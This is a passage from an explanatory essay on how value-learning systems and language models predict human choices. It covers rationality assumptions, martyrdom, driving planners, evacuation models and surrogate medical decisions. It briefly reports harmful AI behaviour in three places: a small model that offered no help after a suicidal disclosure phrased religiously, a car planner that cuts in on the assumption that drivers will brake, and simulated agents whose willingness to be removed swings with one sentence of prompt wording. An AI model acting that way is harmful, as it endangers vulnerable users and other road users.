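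They also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about values than perfectly rational behaviour if the learner understands the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of values, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever its values. The learner scored 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would have got by guessing evenly among the four. A driver that planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if its values gave enough weight to speed, and the learner's score improved, falling to 0.690. Refusals in court are informative in the same way, because people with different values answer differently there, but a learner can use them only if it has a hypothesis about faith.

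Hong and colleagues also used simulated biases, but they collected data from ten volunteers as well. The volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the volunteers and treated it as the true human. A learner then had to infer the pad's location from how the program flew.

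A learner that assumes expert flying tends to mistake a pilot's error for a choice of target, much as the other learner mistook the prisoners' refusals for a wish to die. Hong and colleagues then improved the learner's model by gradually mixing in more of the real players' behaviour. The error in the inferred location fell as the model improved, and small errors in the model never caused sudden large errors in the location. The result is encouraging, though the learner had to infer only one number, and the possibilities it considered included the right answer.

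### Wrong lists of options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan tested the effects of a wrong choice set in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A simulated person showed a robot the best route they could think of to a goal, and the robot inferred how the person felt about crossing lava and taking a long time. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The researchers measured how many fewer points a robot with the wrong choice set earned than one with the right set.

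In at least half the cases the robot lost nothing, because its inference was not wrong enough to change its route. When both lists contained the best option, the robot lost 0.04 points on average if its list was a subset of the person's, and gained 0.04 if its list was the larger one. These averages are equal and opposite because swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain.

The bad cases came when neither list contained the other and the best option was only on the robot's list. The average loss in these cases was 2.06 points, and the largest was 24.7. For example, the person may have to choose between two terrible routes and take the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot concludes that the person enjoys both lava and delay.

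The prisoner's case can go wrong in this way. Suppose an observer knows that the prisoner's cell door was unlocked, but not that the court would have spared him for renouncing his faith. The observer thinks he is choosing between fleeing and dying, while the prisoner, who doesn't know about the door, is choosing between renouncing his faith and dying. He dies, and the observer infers that he preferred death to freedom. The observer has inferred the same death wish as the learner that had no term for faith, but because of a mistake about the prisoner's options.

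An observer who knew about both the door and the court's offer would still overrate his wish for death after seeing him die, but could at least infer that he thought renouncing was worse than dying.

Deleting fatal options from the list causes a different problem. A refusal would expose the error, but the learner may never see one. Suppose the court also offers exile, which means leaving his family, and the prisoner rates how bad each option is at 10 for death, 11 for exile and 12 for renouncing. Of a thousand men like him, about 665 die, 245 go into exile and 90 renounce. A learner with records of only the 335 survivors finds that exile is better than renouncing by 1 unit.

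That is exactly right, because under the Boltzmann rule the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what other options are available. The learner's model fits all of its records, which contain no sign that two thirds of the men are dead. If it then has to forecast what the next thousand men will do, it will predict that 731 of them go into exile.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should give the robot a longer list of options, because that makes the worst kind of error less likely. Adding a fatal option barely reduces accuracy when people do avoid it. With death valued at −10 and the alternative at 0, it lowers the predicted probability of the alternative by 0.005 percentage points. But a longer list can also make inference worse. In one of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's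 list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one extra route made the robot's inference much worse, and the robot lost 0.67 points.

### Where the optimists and the pessimists agree

Skalse and Abate say their results seriously challenge the use of IRL to discover what people want, while Hong and colleagues think their results support an optimistic view. The two sets of theorems are compatible. Both groups prove that a small error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the inferred values, and neither expects anyone to build a perfect model of people. They differ over whether the worst cases are likely enough to worry about.

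They also do not dispute that, in experiments, better models generally gave better inferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which treats the theory of both problems in one framework, cites experimental evidence that errors shrink as the behavioural model improves.

None of these optimistic findings covers a learner whose hypotheses leave out the value in question. Chan and colleagues and Freedman and colleagues included the true reward function among the learner's hypotheses, and Hong and colleagues gave their learner a range that contained it. The findings also concern small errors, and a model that forecasts one refusal in 22,000 when 88 in 100 refuse makes a very large one.

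Recent work tries to rely less on a behavioural model, but it still needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study learning from several people, none of whom acts perfectly. For each person, someone sets a limit on how far that person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The learner then keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

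Kim and colleagues prove that their method can come as close as desired to the right set of reward functions in cases where two standard methods, maximum entropy and learning from ranked demonstrations, keep an error of fixed size. Their method returns a range of answers instead of one overconfident answer. But the proof assumes that the declared limits are wide enough to include the truth.

A simplified version of the prisoners' case shows how much depends on that. Suppose the modeller assumes that the prisoners fall short of their best outcome by at most 1 unit on average, and again leaves out faith, so that renouncing has a value of 0. If death is worth −10, their average shortfall is 8.8, because 88 per cent of them choose it. The learner therefore rules out −10 and keeps only values of death between about −1.1 and +8.3. If the modeller includes faith and renouncing is worth −12, the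 average shortfall is only 0.24, and −10 remains possible. Without faith, the modeller could keep −10 only by allowing an average shortfall of at least 8.8, which means assuming in advance that the prisoners chose very badly.

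## Whether language models expect people to be self-interested

Those learners went wrong because a modeller had left faith off the list of things a prisoner might value. Nobody writes such a list for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including lives of the saints and records of heresy trials as well as economics textbooks. Its learned information about people is spread across billions of numerical weights, and no single weight is a penalty on death.

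A language model's forecasts therefore depend on the preceding text. If the prisoner's story opens like a martyr's biography, the most likely continuation is that he refuses. If the same facts appear as an exercise in rational choice, the most likely answer may be that he signs. A model trained on thousands of accounts of refusal is unlikely to give refusal a probability of zero, so the self-preservation assumption would show up as a tendency to give refusal too low a probability in some contexts. The error could also go the other way. An observer who studied only the survivors of those trials would see the 120 men in a thousand who renounced, but chroniclers prefer to write about the 880 who refused, so a model trained on their accounts might give refusal too high a probability.

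Developers then train the model further to make it a helpful assistant, which may narrow the range of people it can imitate. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this step on real conversations from Reddit. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was typically 50 to 100 per cent higher afterwards. They argue that the extra training replaces many voices with one agreeable voice and plays down negative traits, leaving most people unrepresented. Because they measured ordinary conversation, their results don't show whether the training also makes models worse at predicting martyrs.

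A language model may be able to describe martyrs without being able to predict who will become one. Even if it can do both when asked, it may not use that information when nobody has mentioned religion. Any current model can tell the story of the martyr Jan Hus. Evidence on whether models can predict what people will do is harder to find, and most of it concerns gambles, surveys and shopping.

### Gambles and rationality

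In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five models to predict how people choose between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They counted a choice as rational if it had the higher expected payoff. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

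| Source of the choices or predictions | Correlation with the rational choice | Correlation with what people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

All five models predicted more rational choices than people made. Without step-by-step reasoning the predictions were noisy, and some of GPT-4 Turbo's answers looked as if it had ignored the probabilities altogether. (When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to what humans had done.)

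The question format may account for part of the gap. A model that reasoned step by step gave the same answer every time, so its forecast was always 0 or 100 per cent. If 60 per cent of people take a gamble, a forecast that everyone will take it is 40 percentage points too high, even though it correctly predicts what the majority will do. But the pattern was only slightly weaker when the researchers asked the models to estimate the percentage directly.

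Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They showed the models 47 decisions about sweets, two at a time, and asked which was better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the decisions correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation fell to 0.87. People also treat one another as more rational than they are, so someone who checks a model's interpretation of a person's behaviour may find it convincing because the checker makes the same mistake.

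None of this shows that the models assume people are selfish, let alone that everyone avoids death. The gambles involved only money, and a martyr can be rational. Under the Boltzmann rule, the models behaved as if β were too high, but β does not determine which option the prisoner prefers. Suppose the system doubles β from 1 to 2. If its utilities correctly rank his faith above his life, the predicted probability that he refuses rises from 88 to 98 per cent. If they rank his life first, that probability falls from one in 22,000 to one in 485 million.

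A high β makes the system learn faster from a refusal, provided it has a hypothesis about faith. Doubling β raises the odds that a single refusal gives in favour of "faith outweighs life" from almost 20,000 to one to more than 400 million to one, because the system then assigns a much lower probability to the refusal being a mistake. Overestimating people's rationality is therefore a different fault from assuming self-preservation, and in this case it would help to correct that assumption.

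Several other studies tested what models choose for themselves. This is only indirect evidence of how they expect people to choose, although Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked the models to predict a person and to play one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people. In a betting task, people staked little when the odds were poor and more as they improved, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90 per cent whatever the odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came fairly close to behaving like a rational agent that is indifferent to risk.

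Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but were often rational in tasks about beliefs. If models' forecasts of people followed the same pattern, they would be poor at predicting the man who thinks the court is bluffing, because his mistake is a false belief.

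Studies of strategic games give little support to the idea that language models are purely selfish. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared models with people, and finds the models fairer, more cooperative or closer to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Greater fairness and cooperation count against pure selfishness. But one of the studies found that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination, so the result depends heavily on the game.

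### Predicting an experiment and explaining a person

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports a much more favourable result. The study used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers under each condition, and the researchers compared these answers across conditions to predict the effects. In an earlier version with a slightly different archive, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which matched or beat human forecasters. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the whole result.

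This is compatible with what Liu and colleagues found, because an effect is a difference between two groups, and an error that is the same for both cancels out. Suppose 60 per cent of people agree with a statement in one condition and 50 per cent in the other. A model that predicts 80 and 70 per cent overestimates both groups by 20 points but still gets the 10-point difference right.

Averages also hide errors about rare people. If 1,000 people came before the court, and ten resembled the prisoner while the rest always renounced, about nine would refuse. A model that predicted no refusals would be off by less than one percentage point and would do very well in a test of average effects, but it would be wrong about nearly all the people who resemble the prisoner.

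The *Nature* study used survey responses, which required no sacrifice from participants. Evidence on behaviour outside surveys is more mixed. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research in which models predicted the results of economic field experiments but did poorly on those involving gender, ethnicity or social norms.

Training models on more data from real people can improve their forecasts. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained existing models further on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies the models had not seen, the best one matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than before the training, and 13 per cent better than GPT-4o. But no such archive covers people who had to choose between their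 faith and their life.

A model can also make the same choices as people without weighing the options as they do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models product choices in which a cue suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. When people think of a purchase as a treat, they care more about quality and less about price. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a treat cue, as a person would be expected to do. But among the ten models whose sensitivity to price and quality the researchers could measure, both shifts matched the human pattern in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue, and both went the opposite way in 12 per cent.

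Sun and colleagues tested the models' own choices but took the human pattern from theory and earlier studies, without asking people the same questions. Their result still illustrates a risk in forecasting. A system might correctly predict that the prisoner will refuse, but attribute his refusal to fear of disgrace when he is acting out of faith. It would then be wrong about what he does when nobody is watching.

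Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what produced it. A system could do the first two just by combining a model that predicts well with one that writes plausible explanations. Wang cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched what people had chosen, and the people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made. Wang warns that fluent text from a model is no better as evidence of what produced a decision.

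A language model could predict an 88 per cent chance of refusal for each of the five men and write a moving paragraph about his faith, although only one of them refuses out of devotion. To get credit for an explanation under Wang's stricter standard, it would have to name a motive for each man in advance and then correctly predict what he does when a clerk explains the paper or his family escapes abroad.

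### Giving a model someone else's values

One remedy is to tell the model what the person values. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested this on seven models with more than 5 million questions. Each prompt began by describing someone who greatly values one of ten things, such as power or tradition, and the model then answered psychological questionnaires. The relations among the ten values resembled those in human studies (a similarity of around 0.8), as did the links between values and behaviour (an average correlation of 0.59).

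That average fell to about 0.42 when the model was given only a completed values questionnaire and had to infer the person's priorities from it. A system monitoring the prisoner would also have to infer priorities, since it has last year's fine to go on and no label that says "devout". The study also covered only mild behaviours (helping, everyday habits and donations), and the largest sacrifice was giving up some money in a charity game. The theory behind the questionnaires is also well known, so the models' training data may have described the pattern they were supposed to reproduce.

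Open conversation produced much worse results. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 simulated people from real respondents to the World Values Survey, each with a biography, a style of speaking and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" to "self-expression". The simulated people then discussed subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and another language model judged which values they expressed.

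In their first two conversations, only 44 per cent of GPT-4o's simulated people, 45 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 32 per cent of Gemma 4 E4B's clearly expressed their assigned values. Few changed much afterwards, so most of the failure was there from the start. The errors also tended towards traditional and survival values. About 10 per cent of the simulated people started with both, but the judge finally put 18 per cent of GPT-4o's, 37 per cent of Gemini's and 39 per cent of Gemma's in that group.

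"Survival" in that survey means a concern for economic and physical security, which is different from self-preservation despite the similar name. A person can rank high on it and still die for a religion. The topics may also explain some of the shift, because people discussing pay, pensions and water naturally talk about security. The experiment does show that a model can lose an unusual set of values before anyone has argued against them.

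The biographies were part of the problem. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details for a sample of 82 people and left only the assigned values, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 71 per cent and Gemini's to 68, though Gemma's reached only 39. This may be why Yehudai and colleagues, whose prompts named a single value and little else, got better results. A model told only that the prisoner puts his faith first might play him well, but if it is also told his age, trade and village, it may revert to playing a typical man of that description.

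Moon and colleagues found that much longer biographies can help, at least with models that have not had assistant training. They gave these models whole life stories and had them play games in which American partisans share money with members of their own party or the other one. In one game, human Democrats gave their own side 0.66 more than they gave Republicans. Qwen 2.5 72B produced a gap of 1.66 when it had only a list of demographic facts, and 0.72 when it had a life story. Life stories did not give the closest match in every comparison, but they gave the most consistent one. So language models can reproduce the behaviour of people who give up a little money out of loyalty to a group, though this is a far smaller sacrifice than the fighters at Kudilah said they would make.

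In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) compared threats to material and symbolic interests in a simulated town of 25 characters, run by a Mistral model and divided into two groups. They repeatedly told the characters that the other group threatened their safety and resources (a material threat), their values and traditions (a symbolic threat), both, or neither. Over three simulated days, material threat raised hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat did (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 in their statistical model). Adding a symbolic threat to a material one made almost no difference.

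By contrast, Ginges and colleagues found that real settlers and refugees became angrier when someone offered them money for what they held sacred. The two studies are hard to compare, because the characters in the town belonged to invented groups with no history. Abdurahman and colleagues accept that this may have weakened the symbolic threats, but reply that it should have weakened the material ones as well. That reply is only partly convincing, because anyone can fear for their safety, but it is hard to care much about a tradition that consists of one sentence in a prompt. Hostility towards others is also different from willingness to die.

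### Religion and sacrifice

Most tests of religion in language models examine how the models talk about it. In *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), models attributed *khushu*, a humble attentiveness before God, more often to devout Muslims than to less observant ones. They attributed frustration or sadness to people with no religion in the same situations. The models therefore describe a person differently when told that he is devout, although the paper calls their grasp of sacred emotions piecemeal.

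Language models rarely bring up religion without being asked. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) examined their answers to everyday ethical questions and scored how far they treated religion as relevant, from 0 (not relevant) to 1 (relevant). The average was 0.084. Scores were higher for questions about grief and loss, and Grok 4.20 was an outlier, but the models left religion out entirely on some questions where people strongly expected it. This is the best available evidence on whether models use what they know about faith without being asked to. But the study covers only advice, and an assistant that avoids religion to stay neutral might still predict a believer's behaviour correctly if asked.

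Models often give the same answer almost every time on religious matters where people disagree. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) asked people and models to make an email more professional when its signature quoted the Quran. People kept the quotation 46 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3 always or almost always kept it, Gemini 1.5 never did, and Claude 3 kept it 27 per cent of the time. A model whose forecasts were this uniform would predict that all or none of the prisoners refuse.

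The opposite of the self-preservation assumption can be just as harmful. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives an example from OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. When a user disclosed suicidal intent in ordinary language, the model recognised the danger and suggested professional help. When the user disclosed it in religious language, the model mistook the plan for an act of faith and offered no help.

The closest test of self-sacrifice concerns the models' own choices. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of AI agents share a lake and vote on laws, one of which can remove an agent from the group. Agents volunteered for their own removal 91 per cent of the time when the proposal included one added sentence, but only 2.5 per cent of the time when it included a different one. Appeals to communal duty made agents more willing to remove themselves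 but no more willing to remove others, while appeals to self-interest made them less willing to remove themselves and more willing to remove others. Removal from a simulation is not death, and the agents were not predicting what people would do. But if predictions about people are even half as sensitive to wording, a model's answer about the prisoner could depend mainly on how the question is phrased.

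Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a language model can predict which people will knowingly accept death. Famous cases, such as Jan Hus's refusal to recant, would be useless because their outcomes are in the model's training data. A fair test would need little-known cases with the names and details changed, each presented both with and without any mention of religion. It would also have to include people who recanted, or a model that always predicted martyrdom would get a perfect score. The lack of such a test matters in practice because researchers have already tried language models in war games and proposed using them to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

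The existing tests also use models that are mostly out of date.

| Test | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 | Predict and play people |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Play people |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Choose for themselves |
| Yehudai and colleagues | Flan-T5, Mixtral, Llama 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen3 | Play people |
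| Moon and colleagues | Mistral Small, Mixtral, Qwen 2.5 | Play people |
| Atif and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 E4B | Play people |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT 5.4 | Choose for themselves |

Newer models have replaced all those that Liu and colleagues tested, and even GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash already have successors. It is hard to guess how the newest models would do. In the gambling study, the more capable models overestimated people's rationality more. Bini and colleagues found that preferences became more human-like with scale, while Sun and colleagues found that neither size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made choices more human-like.

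## Traffic, evacuation and medicine: systems that count on people to protect themselves

Engineers were building predictions about people into machines long before anyone could ask a language model for one. Some of these predictions concern people in danger, such as a driver cut off by another car, a family in a burning building, or an unconscious patient who needs blood. Drivers and families seldom face a choice like the prisoner's, but a system can still fail them by expecting each person to put their own safety first.

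### A car that relies on the other driver to brake

A cautious self-driving car predicts where other cars will go and plans to keep out of their way. In heavy traffic it may wait a long time for a gap. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a planner that also predicts how other drivers will respond to the car. In simplified form, it solves one problem inside another:

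best plan = the a that maximises R_car(a, h*(a))

h*(a) = the h that maximises R_driver(a, h)

Here a is something the car might do over the next few seconds, h is something the driver might do in response, and h*(a) is the response that gives the driver the highest reward. R_car and R_driver are their reward functions. For each plan a, the planner works out the driver's best response, then chooses the plan that gives the car the highest reward.

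In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes the driver's reward function as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the road. The researchers used IRL to learn the weights from driving in a simulator. People who drive carefully keep clear of other cars, so collision avoidance gets a substantial weight. The self-preservation assumption therefore enters through h*. If the autonomous car cuts in, the driver's best reply is to brake, and the planner treats the braking as certain.

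The planner cuts in, though nobody instructed it to, because under this model of the driver doing so gets the car where it is going sooner. In the same situation, a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them.

Suppose cutting in saves three seconds, and a collision is as bad as a million seconds of delay. (That is about twelve days, a low price for a crash that could kill someone.) If the driver fails to brake with probability q, the expected gain in seconds is

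3 · (1 − q) − 1,000,000 · q

which is positive only when q is below about three in a million. The planner sets q at zero, so the cost of a collision drops out of the calculation however large it is. No simulator study of ordinary size could show that q is really below three in a million.

A driver can fail to brake without valuing anything above his life. He may not have seen the car, or the road may be icy. He may also have heard that self-driving cars always give way, and so expect the car to brake while its planner predicts that he will. The planner would then have misjudged the driver's beliefs, as in the case of the man who thinks the court is bluffing.

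Replanning offers some protection. The car carries out only the first step of its plan before computing a new one, so it can still pull back if the driver keeps coming. But each new plan uses the same model of the driver, which keeps predicting that he will brake now, even though he hasn't so far, until braking can no longer prevent a crash.

Ten licensed drivers tried the planner in a simulator. They slowed down when the car merged in front of them, though not exactly as the model predicted. The researchers intended their model for everyday driving and accepted that it would work badly against an adversary. In a companion paper the same year, they gave the car an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. Before merging, a car with this reward may edge toward the next lane to see whether the driver reacts.

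### Playing chicken with pedestrians

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) says that developers commonly program automated vehicles to always yield to pedestrians. Once pedestrians learn this, they can step out whenever they like, and the vehicle may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

One proposed solution uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In a one-turn version for a crossing, the car and the pedestrian each choose whether to yield, which loses them one second, or to keep going. If both keep going, they collide, which is as bad for each as losing C seconds. At the symmetric equilibrium, each keeps going with probability 1/C, because the expected loss from keeping going then equals the one second lost by yielding.

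With C at 100, each keeps going one time in a hundred, and they collide once in 10,000 meetings. If the pedestrian is looking at his phone and never yields, the car still keeps going one time in a hundred, so it hits him once in a hundred meetings. The low collision rate depended on the pedestrian yielding for fear of being hit, which he can't do if he hasn't noticed the car.

*Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes a more realistic version called sequential chicken, in which both sides repeatedly choose between slowing down and continuing. Soni and Fox tested it with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times, taking small steps to match its top speed of 0.2 metres per second. When choosing whether to slow down, the vehicle treated a collision as equal to a delay of 100 seconds. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

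The volunteers were more likely to have yielded the closer they came to the crossing point, much as the model predicts. However, the best-fitting value of C was only 3 seconds, which, taken literally, means they would rather let the vehicle hit them than wait 4 seconds.

Soni and Fox do not take the fitted value literally. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and the volunteers knew that someone could stop it. Three of them forced emergency stops and later said they had been testing the operator on purpose. The model also counted coming uncomfortably close as a collision. The fitted value therefore reflects both how much people dislike being hit and how likely they thought it was. If a designer mistook it for a fact about pedestrians and used it in the one-turn game, the car would keep going one time in three.

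### Lowering confidence when people do something unexpected

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed a different way to handle unreliable models of people in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot uses the Boltzmann rule, but they interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, while others interpret it as the person's rationality. The robot's estimate of β rises when the person does what the model predicts, which makes its forecasts more precise, and falls when the person does something unlikely under the model, which spreads the forecasts over more possibilities.

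The robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the person moves, giving older observations less weight. It then plans a path on which the estimated chance of a collision stays below 1 per cent.

Fisac and colleagues did not test cars that cut in, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that in a car's model, braking is worth 10 units more to the other driver than keeping going, and the car assigns a 99 per cent probability to β being 1 and a 1 per cent probability to it being 0.1. The car then calculates a chance of about 0.3 per cent that the driver will keep going, so it begins to merge. If the driver keeps going for a moment, the probability that β is 0.1 rises to 98 per cent, and the chance that he will do so again rises to about 26 per cent. This is far above the limit, so the car withdraws.

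The car's model still treats braking as the driver's most likely action and doesn't explain why he didn't brake. That hardly matters for avoiding a collision. A low β made it hard to infer the prisoner's values from his refusal, but it is useful here because the car only needs to make less confident predictions. The warning also comes early enough to act on, as long as the driver's first unexpected move isn't fatal.

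The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a small simulated drone with four rotors crossed the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with two that kept β fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05.

| What the robot did not know | Distance kept from the person | Time the robot took |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Similar for all three | Little difference |
| There was a coffee spill in the person's way | Adaptive robot kept farther away | Adaptive robot was faster |
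| The person's last destination | Similar for all three | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster |

The method has limits that matter in traffic. Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person does not react to the robot, whereas Sadigh and colleagues assumed the opposite. Fisac and colleagues also considered only one person at a time, and their shortcut for estimating the risk of a whole path tends to underestimate it, though the robot partly makes up for this by replanning.

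Researchers are still developing both lines of work. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the calculation that Fisac and colleagues used. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) is a benchmark that gives AI agents three driving problems: a standoff, a pedestrian who may cross or only lurch toward the road, and a merge beside a driver who may or may not make room. The agent cannot see the other person's intentions, so assuming that people yield would be a poor strategy.

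None of these studies reports a crash in which a planner had relied on someone to yield, so this kind of harm on the road is possible but undocumented. If Soni and Fox are right about common practice, the usual fault today is that vehicles always yield, and so don't need pedestrians to protect themselves.

### People who do not head for the nearest exit

Designers of escape routes have often assumed that people leave by the closest available exit, and the simplest evacuation simulations rest on the same assumption. An older view held that people panic in a fire and fight each other to get out. Both views treat a crowd as individuals who are each trying to save themselves.

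In *Movement toward the Familiar*, Jonathan Sime tested these ideas on the 1973 fire that destroyed much of the Summerland leisure complex on the Isle of Man. He analysed how 75 people escaped from one of its bars. Distance to an exit mattered, but so did people's ties to places and to one another. Staff generally left by the fire exit, whereas customers who had become separated from their companions left by the entrance they knew.

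Sime also studied 128 people in another part of the building, and found that families and friends tended to choose what was best for the group, sometimes at great personal risk. *Everyone for themselves*, a comparison of how survivors of emergencies behaved, cites his work as evidence that people prefer to stay with loved ones even at risk of death.

A parent who goes back for a child risks death but does not face it as a certainty, so a finite utility function can describe the choice. Suppose that leaving at once gives the parent a 1 per cent chance of dying and the child a 50 per cent chance. Going back raises the parent's risk to 10 per cent and lowers the child's to 15 per cent. If a model counts only the parent's own death, as a loss of 10, going back is worse by 0.9 units, and with β at 1 the model predicts that the parent will go back 29 per cent of the time. If the child's death also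 counts as a loss of 10, going back is better by 2.6 units, and the prediction rises to 93 per cent. In a simulation that sends everyone to the nearest exit, the parent never goes back.

Even people who take no extra risk for their families can upset an evacuation plan that assumes everyone uses the nearest exit. Suppose a hall holds 1,000 people and has a main entrance and an emergency exit, each of which lets through 100 people a minute. If half the people are closest to each door, a simulation that sends everyone to the nearest one empties the hall in five minutes. But if 300 of those near the emergency exit go to the main entrance, because they came in that way or expect to find their relatives there, 800 people have to leave through it. That takes eight minutes, and the emergency exit is unused for the last six.

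Many newer simulations include such ties. *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations* (2023) is a systematic review of models in which people form groups, help each other or share information. *Social groups in pedestrian crowds* (2021) notes that modellers often add these ties as special rules, such as a 2005 rule that makes people wait and turn back if a member of their group is missing. Groups usually slow an evacuation, although parents who pick up their children can speed one up.

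Companions who look for each other before leaving can slow an evacuation considerably. *An Entropy-Based Combined Behavior Model for Crowd Evacuation* simulated a room with 0, 20, 40 or 60 such pairs. The more pairs there were, the longer the evacuation took and the more disordered the crowd became. A planner who left out the pairs would therefore predict a faster evacuation than people could achieve.

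Family ties are still easy to overlook. A university worked with researchers to simulate how people would leave its graduation ceremony in an emergency, using language models to play the people. According to *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), the team had already revised the simulation several times before it watched the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the attendees were family or friends of the students. After the ceremony, many students went looking for them, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating.

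The researchers then rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 characters and gave families goals of their own. Three of the officials involved judged that its ordinary crowd movements matched their experience. No emergency occurred that day, so neither the researchers nor the officials know whether the simulation would correctly predict how crowds move in one.

People's ties also affect where they go after they escape. *Social homophily predicts evacuation destination choice and long-term displacement decisions* (2025) compares the destinations of people who fled the Marshall Fire in Colorado with destinations drawn at random from places at a similar distance. Each place's chance of being drawn was proportional to its population divided by the square of its distance. Social similarity between a person's home area and the destination helped predict where people went.

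The error in the models is therefore well documented, but none of these studies links a death to a simulation that contained it. Not all of the error is about self-preservation, either, because someone who leaves by a familiar door may want to survive as much as anyone else but trust the route he knows.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Medicine has a forecasting problem much closer to the prisoner's. When an adult is too ill to decide on treatment, doctors in many countries ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, published in September 2026, divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A computer might help with the factual question.

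Since researchers can't ask an unconscious patient, they usually ask healthy or conscious people what treatment they would want in hypothetical cases, then ask their relatives to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90 per cent of the cases involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Relatives were right 68 per cent of the time, a figure that *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* also cites. Relatives the patients had chosen did no better than those the law assigned, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't significantly help.

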